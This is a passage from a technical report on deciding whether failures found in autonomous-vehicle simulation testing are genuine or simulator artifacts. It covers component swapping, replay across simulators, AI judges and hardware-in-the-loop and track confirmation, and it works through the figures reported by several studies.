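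The validators mislabelled failures as passes in less than 3% of tests, but if a mature system fails in only 1% of tests, an error rate that high could mean they missed every failure. Renaming the oracle a validator also assumes that a predicted failure means the test is invalid. One example rule in the 2025 paper predicts that a car will leave its lane if the road angle exceeds 64 degrees and the car is doing at least 100 kilometres per hour. The test may well be invalid if the tester imposed that speed, but if the planner chose it, the rule describes a defect.

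### Avoidable and unavoidable collisions

An avoidability test rewinds the simulation to a moment before the failure and changes how the vehicle is controlled from there. Nishiyama and colleagues rewind by one reaction time and try two alternatives. The first keeps the same planner but searches for settings that would have prevented the collision. The second hands control to a reference agent trained to avoid collisions, which estimates the chance of a crash after each possible action and picks the safest one. They use a trained agent because simply braking hard can cause a rear-end collision. The other vehicles react to the new behaviour instead of replaying their old paths.

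Searching over the planner's settings and running a reference agent can lead to different conclusions about whether a collision was avoidable. The planner in the crosswalk test ignored pedestrians outside the road. If none of its settings controls this, the search would class the collision as unavoidable, even though a reference agent might avoid it easily.

Rewinding by only one reaction time can also hide an earlier mistake. Suppose the supply vehicle passes a parked truck at 25 miles per hour and a pedestrian steps out from behind it, 8 metres ahead. The vehicle needs 10 metres to stop, 0.9 for the planner to react and 9.1 to brake, so it hits the pedestrian at about 12 miles per hour, a little under a second after the pedestrian appears. A one-second rewind puts the vehicle less than 9 metres away, still at full speed, where no controller can stop it in time. At 15 miles per hour it could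 have stopped within 4 metres, so the mistake was passing the truck too fast, which the planner decided to do several seconds earlier.

Nishiyama and colleagues keep the rewind short because restarting much earlier could change the whole course of the run. A tester can still try rewinds of one, two, four and eight seconds and note when the collision first becomes avoidable. The reference agent must have no more information than the real sensors could provide. With a two-second rewind, an agent that reads true positions from the simulator would brake for the pedestrian behind the truck, whom the sensors couldn't see, and the collision would look avoidable for the wrong reason.

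Simple rules can replace a reference agent. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds before it, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to one side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. The stopping distance assumes a deceleration of 6.5 metres per second squared and adds a margin of 1.5 metres, which gives 11.1 metres at 25 miles per hour. The lane was still clear two seconds before the supply vehicle's collision, so the collision would be avoidable under this rule, taken literally, but is unavoidable under the one-second rewind.

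Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and describe the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault. With the same search method, 40% of collisions were avoidable in one experimental setup and 80% in another that used a different speed policy for the car. The deceleration is also too high for wet gravel. An avoidable collision can still be an artifact, because a cautious controller may have avoided a collision caused by simulated brakes that are weaker than the real ones.

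### Swapping components

To find the cause, the tester can replace one part of the simulated system at a time and check whether the failure remains. In the supply vehicle, a sensor model produces measurements, perception software turns them into a list of objects, a planner chooses the speed, and a dynamics model moves the vehicle. The tester can give the planner the pedestrian's true position instead of the perceived one, try a reference planner, or use a dynamics model fitted to data from a test range.

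Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 25 miles per hour when a pedestrian comes into view 16 metres ahead. The perception software needs 0.4 seconds to confirm the pedestrian, during which the vehicle travels 4.5 metres. The planner's reaction adds 0.9 metres, a half-second delay in the simulated brakes adds 5.6, and braking takes another 9.1. The vehicle therefore needs 20.1 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian.

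| Swap | Distance needed to stop | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 m | Yes |
| True positions, with no delay | 15.6 m | No |
| A planner that reacts instantly | 19.2 m | Yes |
| Brakes that respond instantly | 14.5 m | No |

Two different swaps remove the collision, so neither proves that the part it replaced is faulty. A swap only shows what the failure depends on, so the tester still has to compare each part with the real vehicle. If the real brakes respond almost at once, the collision is an artifact and the perception software may be working normally. If the real brakes also take half a second, and the other simulated delays match the real ones, the failure is genuine, because the vehicle is driving too fast for its delays.

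Some failures persist when components are swapped one at a time. Had the pedestrian appeared 12 metres ahead, neither true positions nor instant brakes alone would have prevented the collision, but together they would have cut the stopping distance to 10 metres. Swapping pairs is therefore worth trying before concluding that the planner is to blame.

Even if the brakes are accurate, a collision that disappears with perfect sensing could come from either the sensor model or the perception software, since using true positions bypasses both. The failure is an artifact if the simulated lidar returns too few points from the pedestrian, and genuine if the points are realistic but the software is slow to recognize them. To find out which, the tester can run the same perception software on real sensor data from a similar scene. The sensor model is the likelier cause if the software confirms the pedestrian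 much faster on the real data, and the software is the likelier cause if it is just as slow.

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports such a comparison for AI models that interpret images of a car's interior. The researchers recreated computer-generated scenes in a real vehicle, using a doll for a baby, and collected 53 pairs of images. For 89% of the features compared, the system was either right on both images or wrong on both. The sample mixed passing and failing tests, so this figure does not measure the share of failures that recurred with real images.

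True positions should come with the same restrictions as the sensor they replace, or the planner will brake for people the sensor could not have seen, such as those behind trucks. The tester can first supply true positions only for visible objects and with the normal delay, and then remove the delay. In the example above, the collision would still happen at the first stage, which shows that the delay matters and errors in the measured position do not. A swap also changes how the vehicle drives, which may change the behaviour of a pedestrian who reacts to it, so the tester should hold the pedestrian to the original path. If the failure is flaky, one clean run after a swap is weak evidence that the swap removed the cause.

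All of this requires access to the connections between components. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends a test interface through which testers can adjust sensor readings, inject software faults and override control algorithms. A program office that wants to use substitution on a contractor's sealed software would be wise to ask for such an interface in the contract.

### Cognitive instrumentation

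The same guidebook recommends cognitive instrumentation, which means recording what happens inside the autonomy software, including sensor readings, the software's internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. The aim is to trace a fault to perception, reasoning or decision-making, and to distinguish coding errors from poor algorithms, insufficient training data and sensor or hardware problems.

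For the supply vehicle, a useful log would record when the first lidar point landed on the pedestrian, when the software detected an object, when it classified the object as a person, where it predicted the person would go, and when it commanded the brakes. If the lidar points arrive on time but the object appears in the software's list 0.4 seconds later, the tester knows where the delay arose without running any swaps. If the software recognized the pedestrian at once but predicted they would wait, better sensing would not have helped.

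This kind of log cannot show whether the simulated lidar points were realistic. It also works less well for a single neural network that turns images directly into steering commands, because it may keep no list of objects to record. The guidebook acknowledges that instrumentation may not make AI components understandable, can produce overwhelming amounts of data, and has few resources to support it yet. Logging also uses computing time, so the tester should check that the failure occurs at the same rate with logging switched off.

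### Grouping similar candidates

A search can return hundreds of candidate failures that share one cause, so diagnosing each one separately would waste most of the effort. Jodat and colleagues (2023) point out that small changes to a failing input often produce more failures from the same fault, and that one can't tell from the distance between two inputs whether their faults differ.

The simplest way to group failures is to compare their scenarios. Ghazal and colleagues divide the space around the car into nine cells and give each scenario a fingerprint listing the cell and approximate speed assigned to each other vehicle at each step. Two scenarios are similar if their fingerprints share many entries. If each has ten entries and eight are the same, they share 8 of 12 distinct entries, so the distance between them is 1 − 8/12, or about 0.33. But the fingerprint describes only the instructions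 to the other vehicles. Two nearly identical cut-ins can end in collisions for different reasons, one because the perception software missed the car and the other because the planner braked too late. Their search, which was meant to produce variety, also averaged 404 distinct clusters of failures from at most 450 scenarios per run, so diagnosing one failure per cluster would have saved little work.

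Grouping candidates by the results of substitution should work better for triage, because it reflects causes. A program can run the same few swaps on every candidate overnight and group those that disappear with true positions but persist with a reference planner. It can also group candidates using the internal log, for example by the first step at which the software's list of objects differs from the simulated scene.

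Any group can still mix artifacts with genuine failures. Suppose that 200 collisions all disappear when the simulator supplies true positions, but 180 happened because the simulated lidar is too sparse and 20 because the perception software confuses crouching people with rocks. A team that diagnoses five at random has a 59% chance of finding only the lidar fault, and might then dismiss all 200. Repairing the lidar model and rerunning the whole group is safer. The team can then diagnose the collisions that remain and find the software fault without examining all 200 by hand.

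### AI models as judges

Language models can analyze logs, and vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text, can analyze the simulated scene. Either could sort candidate failures much faster than engineers can. The most useful measure of such a model for triage would be how often its classifications match engineers' existing diagnoses. Researchers have more often tested related abilities, such as judging whether a scene looks realistic.

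Wu, Lu and Arrieta (2025), in *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism*, make small changes to driving scenarios and check whether a language model's judgement of their realism stays the same. They found that some models are more stable than others. Stability is necessary for triage, because a verdict shouldn't change when a car moves a few centimetres. It isn't sufficient, because a model that called every scenario realistic would also be stable.

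Agreement between models is not enough either. *LangDriveCTRL* (2025) used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to evaluate driving scenes edited by three methods. All three models ranked the same method best, but their estimates of its collision rate were 0.58%, 1.98% and 0.16%, a twelvefold spread. This spread matters little for choosing an editing method, but a triage team needs the right answer for each scene, and the models must have disagreed on some scenes.

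Human experts can agree closely on which video of simulated driving is better. In *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), 15 experts compared videos of 60 scenarios from five simulators. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.86 and 0.97, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. But a convincing video can still come from a simulator with the wrong friction. AI judges face the same difficulty. *WorldLens* (2025) instructs its vision-language judge to give a score from 1 to 10 based only on visible evidence, such as flicker, distorted shapes or objects that pass through each other. Such a judge could catch a pedestrian who sinks into the road, but would probably miss brakes that respond half a second late.

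Unusual scenes may be especially hard for vision-language models, and failure search tends to return unusual scenes. *ReGen* (2025) tested off-the-shelf models on what a car should do in simulated scenes. The models did better when the right answer was a common manoeuvre, such as stopping for an object in the road, than when it was a less usual one. Newer models may do better, but *Seeing Clearly, Forgetting Deeply* (2025) warns that some bias in an AI judge is inevitable. It used GPT-4o to compare 1,000 pairs of driving videos and treats the model's verdicts as a supplement to human judgement.

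A test team can measure the agreement itself by running the model on old candidates whose causes are known, and it should count missed genuine failures separately. If 90 of 100 candidates are artifacts, a model that labels every candidate an artifact matches the experts 90% of the time but misses all ten genuine failures. Until a model has passed such a test on the team's own simulator, using it to decide which candidates engineers examine first is safer than using it to close any. A model working as an agent could also run the swaps and the shorter time steps, and engineers could then check the results instead of relying on its interpretation of a video.

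## Replaying candidates in other and better simulators

Swapping parts inside one simulator shows which part a failure depends on, but not whether that part is accurate. Before going to a test range, the tester can run the candidate failure in a second simulator, preferably one that other engineers wrote with different simplifications. If the supply vehicle hits the pedestrian there too, the failure is less likely to come from a fault peculiar to the original simulator. How much less likely depends on what the tester replays and on how many errors the two simulators share.

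### Commands, scenarios and fresh searches

The narrowest kind of replay sends the recorded throttle, brake and steering commands to the second simulator's vehicle, with the autonomy software switched off. It compares only how the two simulated vehicles move. In the earlier braking example, the brakes responded half a second late, so the vehicle needed 20.1 metres to stop, and it hit a pedestrian 16 metres away. If the second simulator's brakes respond at once, the same commands stop the vehicle in 14.5 metres, so the collision depended on the brake model. If the vehicle still hits the pedestrian, either the brakes aren't the cause or both simulators have the same braking error.

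Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used command replay to check a digital twin (a simulator that copies one particular vehicle) of a small-scale car that drove on indoor tracks. They sent the real car's recorded commands to the twin and compared the paths. On straight runs averaging 2.87 metres, the twin's car went 0.87 metres too far. The radius of its left turns was 0.81 metres too small, out of 1.79, while the radius of its right turns was off by only 0.16 metres, out of 1.14. They suspect that the twin was calibrated using right turns. A failure search in this twin could produce artifacts on left-hand bends that it would not produce on right-hand ones.

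Command replay cannot show whether the software would fail in the second simulator, because nothing corrects the vehicle's course. If the second simulator's vehicle pulls 2 degrees to one side, it is 1.7 metres off its path after 50 metres and may miss the pedestrian for that reason alone. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* similarly distinguishes processing a fixed sequence of recorded inputs from closed-loop execution, in which the software's actions change what it senses next.

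To test the software as well, the tester re-runs the scenario in the second simulator with the same starting positions, speeds and disturbances. The software reacts afresh to the new sensor models' output. If the vehicle collides again, the software has failed in both simulators, but possibly for different reasons, so the tester should also compare the vehicle's position, speed and detections in the two runs.

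A re-run without the failure is harder to interpret. Suppose the vehicle reaches the crossing 0.3 seconds later in the second simulator. A pedestrian who walks at 1.5 metres per second on a fixed schedule will be 45 centimetres further along, perhaps just out of the vehicle's way, whereas one who sets off when the vehicle is 30 metres away would still meet it in the same place. Some disturbances also have no counterpart in the second simulator. For example, errors that a search added to the pedestrian's measured position cannot be passed to a simulator that generates individual lidar returns.

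The tester can allow for such shifts by searching the second simulator near the old failure. A failure found this way may not be the original one, and the new search will favour the second simulator's errors just as the original search favoured those of the first. If the search finds nothing, that is stronger evidence than one clean re-run that the original failure was an artifact, as long as the search had enough runs to find a failure if one was there.

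In US defence programmes, one organization may find a candidate and another may replay it. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that contractor, developmental and operational testing differ in objectives and fidelity, which makes their results hard to combine. A government team can't replay a candidate from only a video and the contractor's verdict. It needs the scenario file, the commands, the disturbances and the exact software version.

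### Ensembles of simulators

Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) build the second simulator into the search itself, using a method they call digital siblings in *Two is Better Than One*. They ran separate searches in two civilian driving simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, for roads on which a lane-keeping network leaves its lane. They then ran the roads from each search in the other simulator, grouped them by the number and sharpness of their bends, and multiplied the two simulators' failure rates for each group. A group that always fails in one simulator and never in the other scores zero, and a group that fails half the time in both scores 0.25.

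They checked these scores against a third simulator, the digital twin of a 1:16 scale car, using two versions each of three networks. In four of the six cases, the combined score predicted the twin's failures better than either simulator alone, but it beat the better simulator by only 0.015 to 0.055 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. In the other two cases, it did slightly worse than the better simulator. The gains over the worse simulator were larger, up to 0.20. Testers rarely know in advance which simulator is better, so the method's main benefit is that it protects them from choosing the worse one.

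Multiplying the rates can also give genuine failures a score of zero. If only one of the simulators models wet gravel, every failure that depends on wet gravel gets that score.

Separate searches can also waste much of their budget on failures that the other simulator will reject. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, therefore developed MultiSim, which runs every new road in two simulators during the search. Each road gets four scores:

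- one score per simulator for the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane, which the search tries to increase;
- the difference between those two distances, which it tries to reduce;
- the road's distance from roads it has already tried, which it tries to increase.

The search ranks one road above another if the first is at least as good on every score and better on at least one, rather than adding these scores together. For example, a road on which the car strays 2.9 metres in one simulator and 2.8 in the other ranks above an equally novel road on which it strays 2.9 and 0.4 metres. A road counts as a failure if the car strays more than 2.2 metres in both simulators.

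To check the results, the MultiSim study re-ran a selection of failing roads five times in a third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if it occurred in all five runs. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings, which merges separate campaigns, and 47% for searches in a single simulator.

The comparison with single-simulator searches is biased in favor of MultiSim. A road from a single-simulator search had to fail in two further simulators, whereas a MultiSim road had already failed in two and had to fail in only one more. If each further simulator independently confirmed about 69% of failures, two would confirm about 47%, so the extra check could explain most of the gap between 47% and 70%. The comparison with digital siblings is fairer because both methods used two simulators in the search and one for the check. The difference in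 validity in that comparison is only five points, although MultiSim found up to 3.4 times as many valid failures on average.

Validity also varied between experiments. With BeamNG and Donkey, a simulator for small-scale cars, it was 99% for one driving network and about 25% for another. *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026) charts the favourable result, in which validity was 99% for MultiSim, 90% for digital siblings, 62% for BeamNG alone and 46% for Donkey alone.

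All of these results come from lane keeping on empty roads. Sorokin and colleagues note that complete driving software is usually tied to one simulator, and that connecting it to several would be much harder than it was in their study. A military team testing a contractor's sealed software may have no second simulator that can run it.

### What agreement is worth

The MultiSim study assumes that a failure in all three simulators indicates a true defect in the driving software. The experiment could not test this assumption because it did not use a real car.

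There are reasons to doubt Udacity's confirmation of the 99%. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and rigid-body physics, so an error in the engine could appear in both. The car in Udacity also steered less sharply than the cars in the other two simulators. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that this may explain both why the car failed so often in Udacity and why Udacity seemed reliable as the confirming simulator. A car that steers poorly will leave the lane on most difficult roads, whatever the software does. A useful control would be to run Udacity on difficult roads that the car had driven successfully in both BeamNG and Donkey. If the car failed on most of those, Udacity's confirmation would be very weak evidence that a failure was genuine.

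Agreement between simulators also doesn't rule out a mistake in the test itself. If a bend is too tight for any car at the required speed, the car will leave the lane in every simulator. The same false failure will also recur in each simulator if the oracle counts a collision as the vehicle's fault when a pedestrian walks into it while it is stationary.

Recurrence in a second simulator is weaker evidence that a failure is genuine when the two simulators share modelling errors. As a rough example, suppose there are 1,000 candidates, each with a 7.6% chance of being genuine, the figure from the first example of search bias. About 76 are genuine and 924 are artifacts. If a second simulator reproduces 80% of the genuine failures (61) and 10% of the artifacts (92), a candidate that recurs has a 61 in 153 chance of being genuine, or about 40%. If shared modelling errors raise the share of artifacts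 that recur to 50% (462), that chance falls to about 12%.

A third simulator helps only if its errors differ from the second's. Suppose it also reproduces 80% of genuine failures and 10% of artifacts, independently of the second. A failure that appears in all three then has an 84% chance of being genuine, up from 40% with two. But if the third simulator has the same physics engine as the second and reproduces 90% of whatever the second reproduced, genuine or not, the chance stays at 40%.

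With the same assumed rates of 80% and 10%, the probability that a candidate is a genuine failure drops from 7.6% to 1.8% if it does not recur on replay. For a candidate from the more accurate simulator in the earlier example, the probability drops from 46% to 16%, which is still too high to close the case.

A test team can estimate how often artifacts recur in a second simulator by planting faults in the first. It could weaken the brakes in the first simulator, collect the false failures that result and count how many recur in the second. The estimate will be too low, because the second simulator does not contain the planted fault. To find errors that both simulators share, the team must compare the simulators with data from the real vehicle.

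Searches that reward agreement between simulators can also miss the cases that most need investigation. MultiSim trained a classifier to skip roads on which the two simulators would probably disagree. This raised the validity rate from 26% to 44% in the weakest BeamNG and Donkey experiment. But on the map of results that the paper examined, the predicted disagreements lay between the roads that passed and the roads that failed. A military team that used such a classifier to look for the boundary of safe operation would skip the cases near that boundary.

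### The backward algorithm

If a failure does not recur exactly, a nearby version of it might. An early method for finding one is the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen introduced in 2018 to learn a video game from a single demonstration. In 2021, Koren and colleagues adapted it to adaptive stress testing, with a failure from a cheap simulator as the demonstration:

1. Search in the low-fidelity simulator until a collision occurs, and convert its disturbances into a form that the high-fidelity simulator accepts.
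2. Start the high-fidelity simulator ten steps before the end of that run, and train a new search to cause a collision from there.
3. After each success, move the starting point four steps further back and continue training.
4. If the search uses up its allowance of attempts without a collision, move back one step anyway. After five consecutive moves back without a failure, reject the candidate as spurious.
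5. Finish when the search can cause a collision from the beginning of the run.

This saves computation because the search has already learned to cause a collision from the later starting points, so each stage has to learn only a few new disturbances. The early training runs are also short.

The search's first successes are weak evidence against the software. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the search first starts only one second before the collision, which at 25 miles per hour leaves the supply vehicle barely enough room to stop. The failure becomes informative only when the search can produce it from a point early enough for the software to have avoided it.

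Koren and colleagues tried the method on their crosswalk test, using simulators that differed in several ways, most of all in perception. The low-fidelity simulator supplied noisy positions and speeds, while the high-fidelity one simulated 30 lidar beams and had the software build a map of occupied space from them. The old sensor errors did not fit the new sensor, so the researchers set those errors to zero and let the search find lidar errors that caused a collision. The backward algorithm found a failure after 6,330 high-fidelity steps, while a search from scratch took 135,000.

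The method also needed 100,000 low-fidelity steps to find the original candidate, but it still reduces total computation unless a low-fidelity step takes more than about 1.3 times as much computation as a high-fidelity step. The advantage was smaller when the simulators differed only in that the low-fidelity one left out a tracker. The method then needed 18,600 high-fidelity steps instead of 44,800, after 112,000 low-fidelity steps, so it reduces total computation only if a low-fidelity step takes less than a quarter of the computation of a high-fidelity step. Reusing what the search had learned at low fidelity cut the 18,600 high-fidelity steps to 2,750.

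None of the case studies measures how often the algorithm is right to reject a candidate. Each one reports a high-fidelity failure that the algorithm found by starting from a low-fidelity one. To check the rejections, the researchers would have needed a set of candidates already known to be genuine or spurious in the high-fidelity simulator, and a count of how many the algorithm sorted correctly.

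This approach will probably reject some failures wrongly. In the same paper, reusing the low-fidelity training usually made the new search faster, but in multiple cases that search found no failure when one trained from scratch did. A team that stopped after the first search would have dismissed failures that the high-fidelity simulator could produce. Koren and colleagues also acknowledge that the approach is unlikely to find high-fidelity failures that have no close low-fidelity counterpart, and that some such failures may exist.

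A successful search is weaker evidence of a genuine failure than a successful re-run of the unmodified scenario. Suppose the search finds a collision near 95% of genuine failures but also near 40% of artifacts, because its thousands of attempts have many chances to trigger the second simulator's errors. Success then raises the chance that the failure is genuine from 7.6% to only 16%, compared with 40% for a re-run that reproduces 10% of artifacts. An unsuccessful search lowers the chance to 0.7%, compared with 1.8% for an unsuccessful re-run. It makes sense to re-run the original scenario first and to record which method reproduced the failure.

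Newer methods combine simulators of different fidelity in a single search. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) describes one that uses multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to both fast low-fidelity runs and slow high-fidelity ones, and so needs fewer of the slow ones.

### How often low-fidelity failures recur

SimFusion provides some of the most direct evidence on how well a fast simulator predicts a detailed one. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both simulators to train the classifier that chooses which one to run.

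The experiments used two civilian driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. Autoware Mini had to brake for a pedestrian or respond to a car cutting in. Its detailed simulator was CARLA, and its fast simulator supplied the true positions of obstacles and used a simplified model of the car's motion. FrenetiX had to change lanes on a highway. Its detailed simulator was BeamNG, and its fast simulator was a lightweight two-dimensional program.

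A footnote in the paper lists precision and recall for each system. Readers can use these to work out how often each combination of results occurred.

| Result per 1,000 paired scenarios | Figures labelled Autoware | Figures labelled FrenetiX |
|---|---|---|
| Both simulators report a failure | 17 | 17 |
| Only the fast simulator reports a failure | 245 | 165 |
| Only the detailed simulator reports a failure | 133 | 50 |
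| Both report a pass | 605 | 768 |
| Agreement | 62% | 78.5% |

By these figures, only 6.5% of the low-fidelity failures recurred at high fidelity for the driving system in the left column, and 9.3% for the one in the right.

The footnote may contain errors, because it conflicts with the main text in two ways. In the main text, Sorokin and colleagues report agreement of 78.5% for Autoware and 62.3% for FrenetiX, which matches the footnote only if its two labels are swapped. They also write that the fast simulator missed failures substantially more often than it reported spurious ones, but the footnote implies the opposite for both systems. If the footnote has those two kinds of disagreement swapped, the shares of low-fidelity failures that recurred would be 11% and 25%, but most did not recur under either reading.

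The fast simulator's results look even less informative when the scenarios that passed in it are considered too. In the left column, scenarios that failed in the fast simulator were less likely to fail in the detailed one than scenarios that passed (6.5% against 18%), and this remains true if the two kinds of disagreement are swapped. In the right column, scenarios that failed in the fast simulator were only slightly more likely to fail in the detailed one (9.3% against 6.1%). The choice of scenarios may explain part of this, because the team mixed random samples with the results of a search, and a search tends to find scenarios in which its simulator is wrong.

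Searches that used only the fast simulator also did badly. For the cut-in scenario, six runs of about 600 tests each found no failures that were confirmed in CARLA. Searches in CARLA alone found an average of 129 failures in 320 tests.

The classifier is also poorly suited to triage because only 1.7% of the paired scenarios, about ten of the 592, failed in both simulators. Its training examples of agreement were therefore almost all scenarios that passed in both, so a prediction of agreement is in effect a prediction of two passes. Such predictions can save computation but give almost no help in deciding whether a particular failure will recur.

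The team also checked which failures the classifier had caused them to miss. They sampled scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and had never run in the detailed one, then ran them in the detailed one. There, 20% of the sampled scenarios failed in the emergency-braking tests and 16% failed in the FrenetiX tests. Across six emergency-braking searches, about 1,000 scenarios ran only in the fast simulator. If the sample was representative, those searches may have missed up to 200 failures while finding about 1,480.

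That trade-off may be acceptable to a developer who wants many failures to fix. A military team that intends to treat the remaining scenarios as safe would need to repeat the audit on its own system. Even if the team checked thirty randomly chosen scenarios and found no missed failures, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10%.

### Why higher fidelity is not ground truth

The SimFusion study treats the detailed simulator's results as correct, so its "missed" and "spurious" failures are cases where the two simulators gave different results. Its CARLA tests advanced in steps of 0.15 seconds, in which a car at 25 miles per hour travels 1.7 metres. The emergency-braking oracle reported a failure if the moving car came within 1 metre of the pedestrian. A log with one position per step could miss the moment when the car was closest, even though CARLA's sensors and physics were far more detailed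 than the fast simulator's.

The reference for digital siblings was also a simulator, the Donkey twin. Biagiola and colleagues chose it partly because earlier work had found that the distributions of a network's steering angles in the twin and on the real small car were statistically indistinguishable. But similar steering over a whole drive does not guarantee similar failures, which can depend on a few moments in one bend.

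Lambertenghi and colleagues compared an extended version of the same Donkey simulator with a real small-scale car. On one obstacle layout, a network that steers directly from camera images left the lane in all five simulated runs and in none of the five real ones. In a different room, it left the lane in all three real runs and in none of the simulated ones. These are very few runs with a small car, but they show that the same digital twin can produce false failures in one place and hide real ones in another.

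Added detail can even make a simulator less accurate for a particular failure. Suppose the supply vehicle's planner has a flaw that appears only when it receives the position of a pedestrian more than 50 metres away. A simple simulator that supplies true positions will expose the flaw. A detailed one that underestimates the lidar's range may not detect the pedestrian until 40 metres, so the vehicle passes the test. If the real lidar detects people at 60 metres, the simple simulator's result is correct, and a team that always trusts the detailed one will dismiss a genuine failure.

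A general claim of high fidelity therefore does not settle a disagreement. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* covers 235 studies, only 61 of which report more than one type of measurement (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics or safety outcomes). It also warns that adding real-world content to a simulation does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests would give the same verdict.

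Testers can put more trust in a simulator that engineers have checked against the real vehicle on the behavior that produced the candidate failure. For a collision caused by late braking, a simple simulator with a brake model fitted to test-range data is more trustworthy than a photorealistic one with default brakes. If nobody has checked either simulator's brake model, testers can't tell whether the failure is genuine until someone measures the real brakes.

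## Confirming failures on hardware

Testers can measure the real brakes with one vehicle and an empty road, but repeating a whole collision requires much more. They therefore tend to replace simulated parts with real ones, one at a time, starting with the vehicle's computer and ending with a full test on a range. If a candidate failure disappears at one step, the simulated part they just replaced most likely caused it.

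### From real computers to real vehicles

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the vehicle's own computer runs the autonomy software while a simulator supplies the sensor data and simulates the vehicle's motion. This exposes the timing artifacts of sped-up simulation and can reveal genuine delays that a paused simulation hides, but it doesn't remove any errors in the simulated brakes, tyres and sensors.

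In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real vehicle drives on an empty track while its software receives simulated sensor data. Cameras or satellite navigation track the vehicle and update its position in the simulation. In mixed-reality testing, the vehicle also uses its own sensors, and a program inserts virtual objects into their data.

Lambertenghi and colleagues tried both vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality testing with their small-scale car. For mixed reality, they drew virtual obstacles over the real camera image, and at each point of the depth image they kept the nearer of the real and virtual distances. On the layout where the camera-based network failed all five simulated runs and no real ones, it also failed all five vehicle-in-the-loop runs but no mixed-reality runs. The false failures persisted with a real car but disappeared with real camera images, so the simulated images probably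 caused them.

On the same layout, a second driving system, which used lidar, had the opposite problem, failing 4 of 8 real runs and none of the 8 simulated ones. It failed 2 of 8 with the vehicle in the loop, at a different obstacle, and 4 of 8 in mixed reality. When the team gave the planner the true obstacle positions, every real and simulated run succeeded, so the failures came from perception. With samples this small, a split as uneven as 4 of 8 against 0 of 8 would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

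Mixed reality still depends on models of the virtual objects. If a simulated pedestrian returns too few lidar points, inserting it into real lidar data carries the error over. The extra equipment can also add errors. With the vehicle in the loop, the small car needed 23 centimetres to stop instead of its usual 18, which is consistent with a delay of about a tenth of a second in the link to the simulator.

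Mixed reality is attractive mainly because a real supply vehicle can meet a virtual crowd without endangering anyone. It also allows bigger scenarios. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2026) combine physical robots with simulated ones to test large groups of connected vehicles in *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles*.

A surrogate is a cheaper or smaller vehicle that runs the same autonomy software. Testing on one avoids the simulator's errors but introduces differences between the surrogate and the vehicle it stands in for. At 25 miles per hour, a half-second brake delay adds 5.6 metres to the supply vehicle's 9.1 metres of braking. On a surrogate limited to 10 miles per hour, the same delay adds 2.2 metres to 1.5 metres of braking, so stopping distance depends much more on delays and much less on tyre grip.

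| Step | What becomes real | Artifact sources removed | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware in the loop | The vehicle's computer | Desktop timing and sped-up simulation | Simulated physics, sensors and actors |
| Vehicle in the loop | Brakes, steering, tyres and ground | Wrong vehicle dynamics | Simulated sensors and actors |
| Mixed reality | Most of the sensor data | Unrealistic images and backgrounds | The look and behaviour of virtual objects |
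| Surrogate vehicle | A complete but different vehicle | The simulator's physics, sensor and timing errors | Differences from the real vehicle |
| Range test | The actual vehicle on real ground | The surrogate's differences as well | Dummies, scripted actors and conditions the range cannot reproduce |

Test teams use these names loosely. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* notes that the names do not fully specify which parts are real, and instead describes each set-up by six components: scenario, actors, perception, localization, actuation, and the computer with its software. For example, Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the driving software on a workstation throughout, so even their real-world runs did not test an onboard computer.

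### From simulation to a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) provided an early benchmark for full-size vehicles in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested a Lincoln sedan running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, at a track in Concord, California, and built a detailed copy of the track in a simulator. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates partway and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian starts walking, how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasts. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, and the car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre.

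About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The team plotted the results and chose seven cases to run on the track: two unsafe cases from the main cluster of failures (F1 and F2), three safe cases close to failures (M1 to M3), and two safe cases surrounded by other safe cases (S1 and S2). They left out other failures, in which the pedestrian started late, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

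| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance in each track run |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 m (collision), 2.24 m, 4.02 m, 6.19 m |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 2.44 m, 3.24 m, 1.58 m, 2.24 m |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 m, 7.89 m |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 m, 8.01 m, 14.38 m, 8.05 m, 8.48 m |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 m, 6.36 m, 5.73 m |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 m, 8.50 m, 7.85 m |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 m, 9.00 m |

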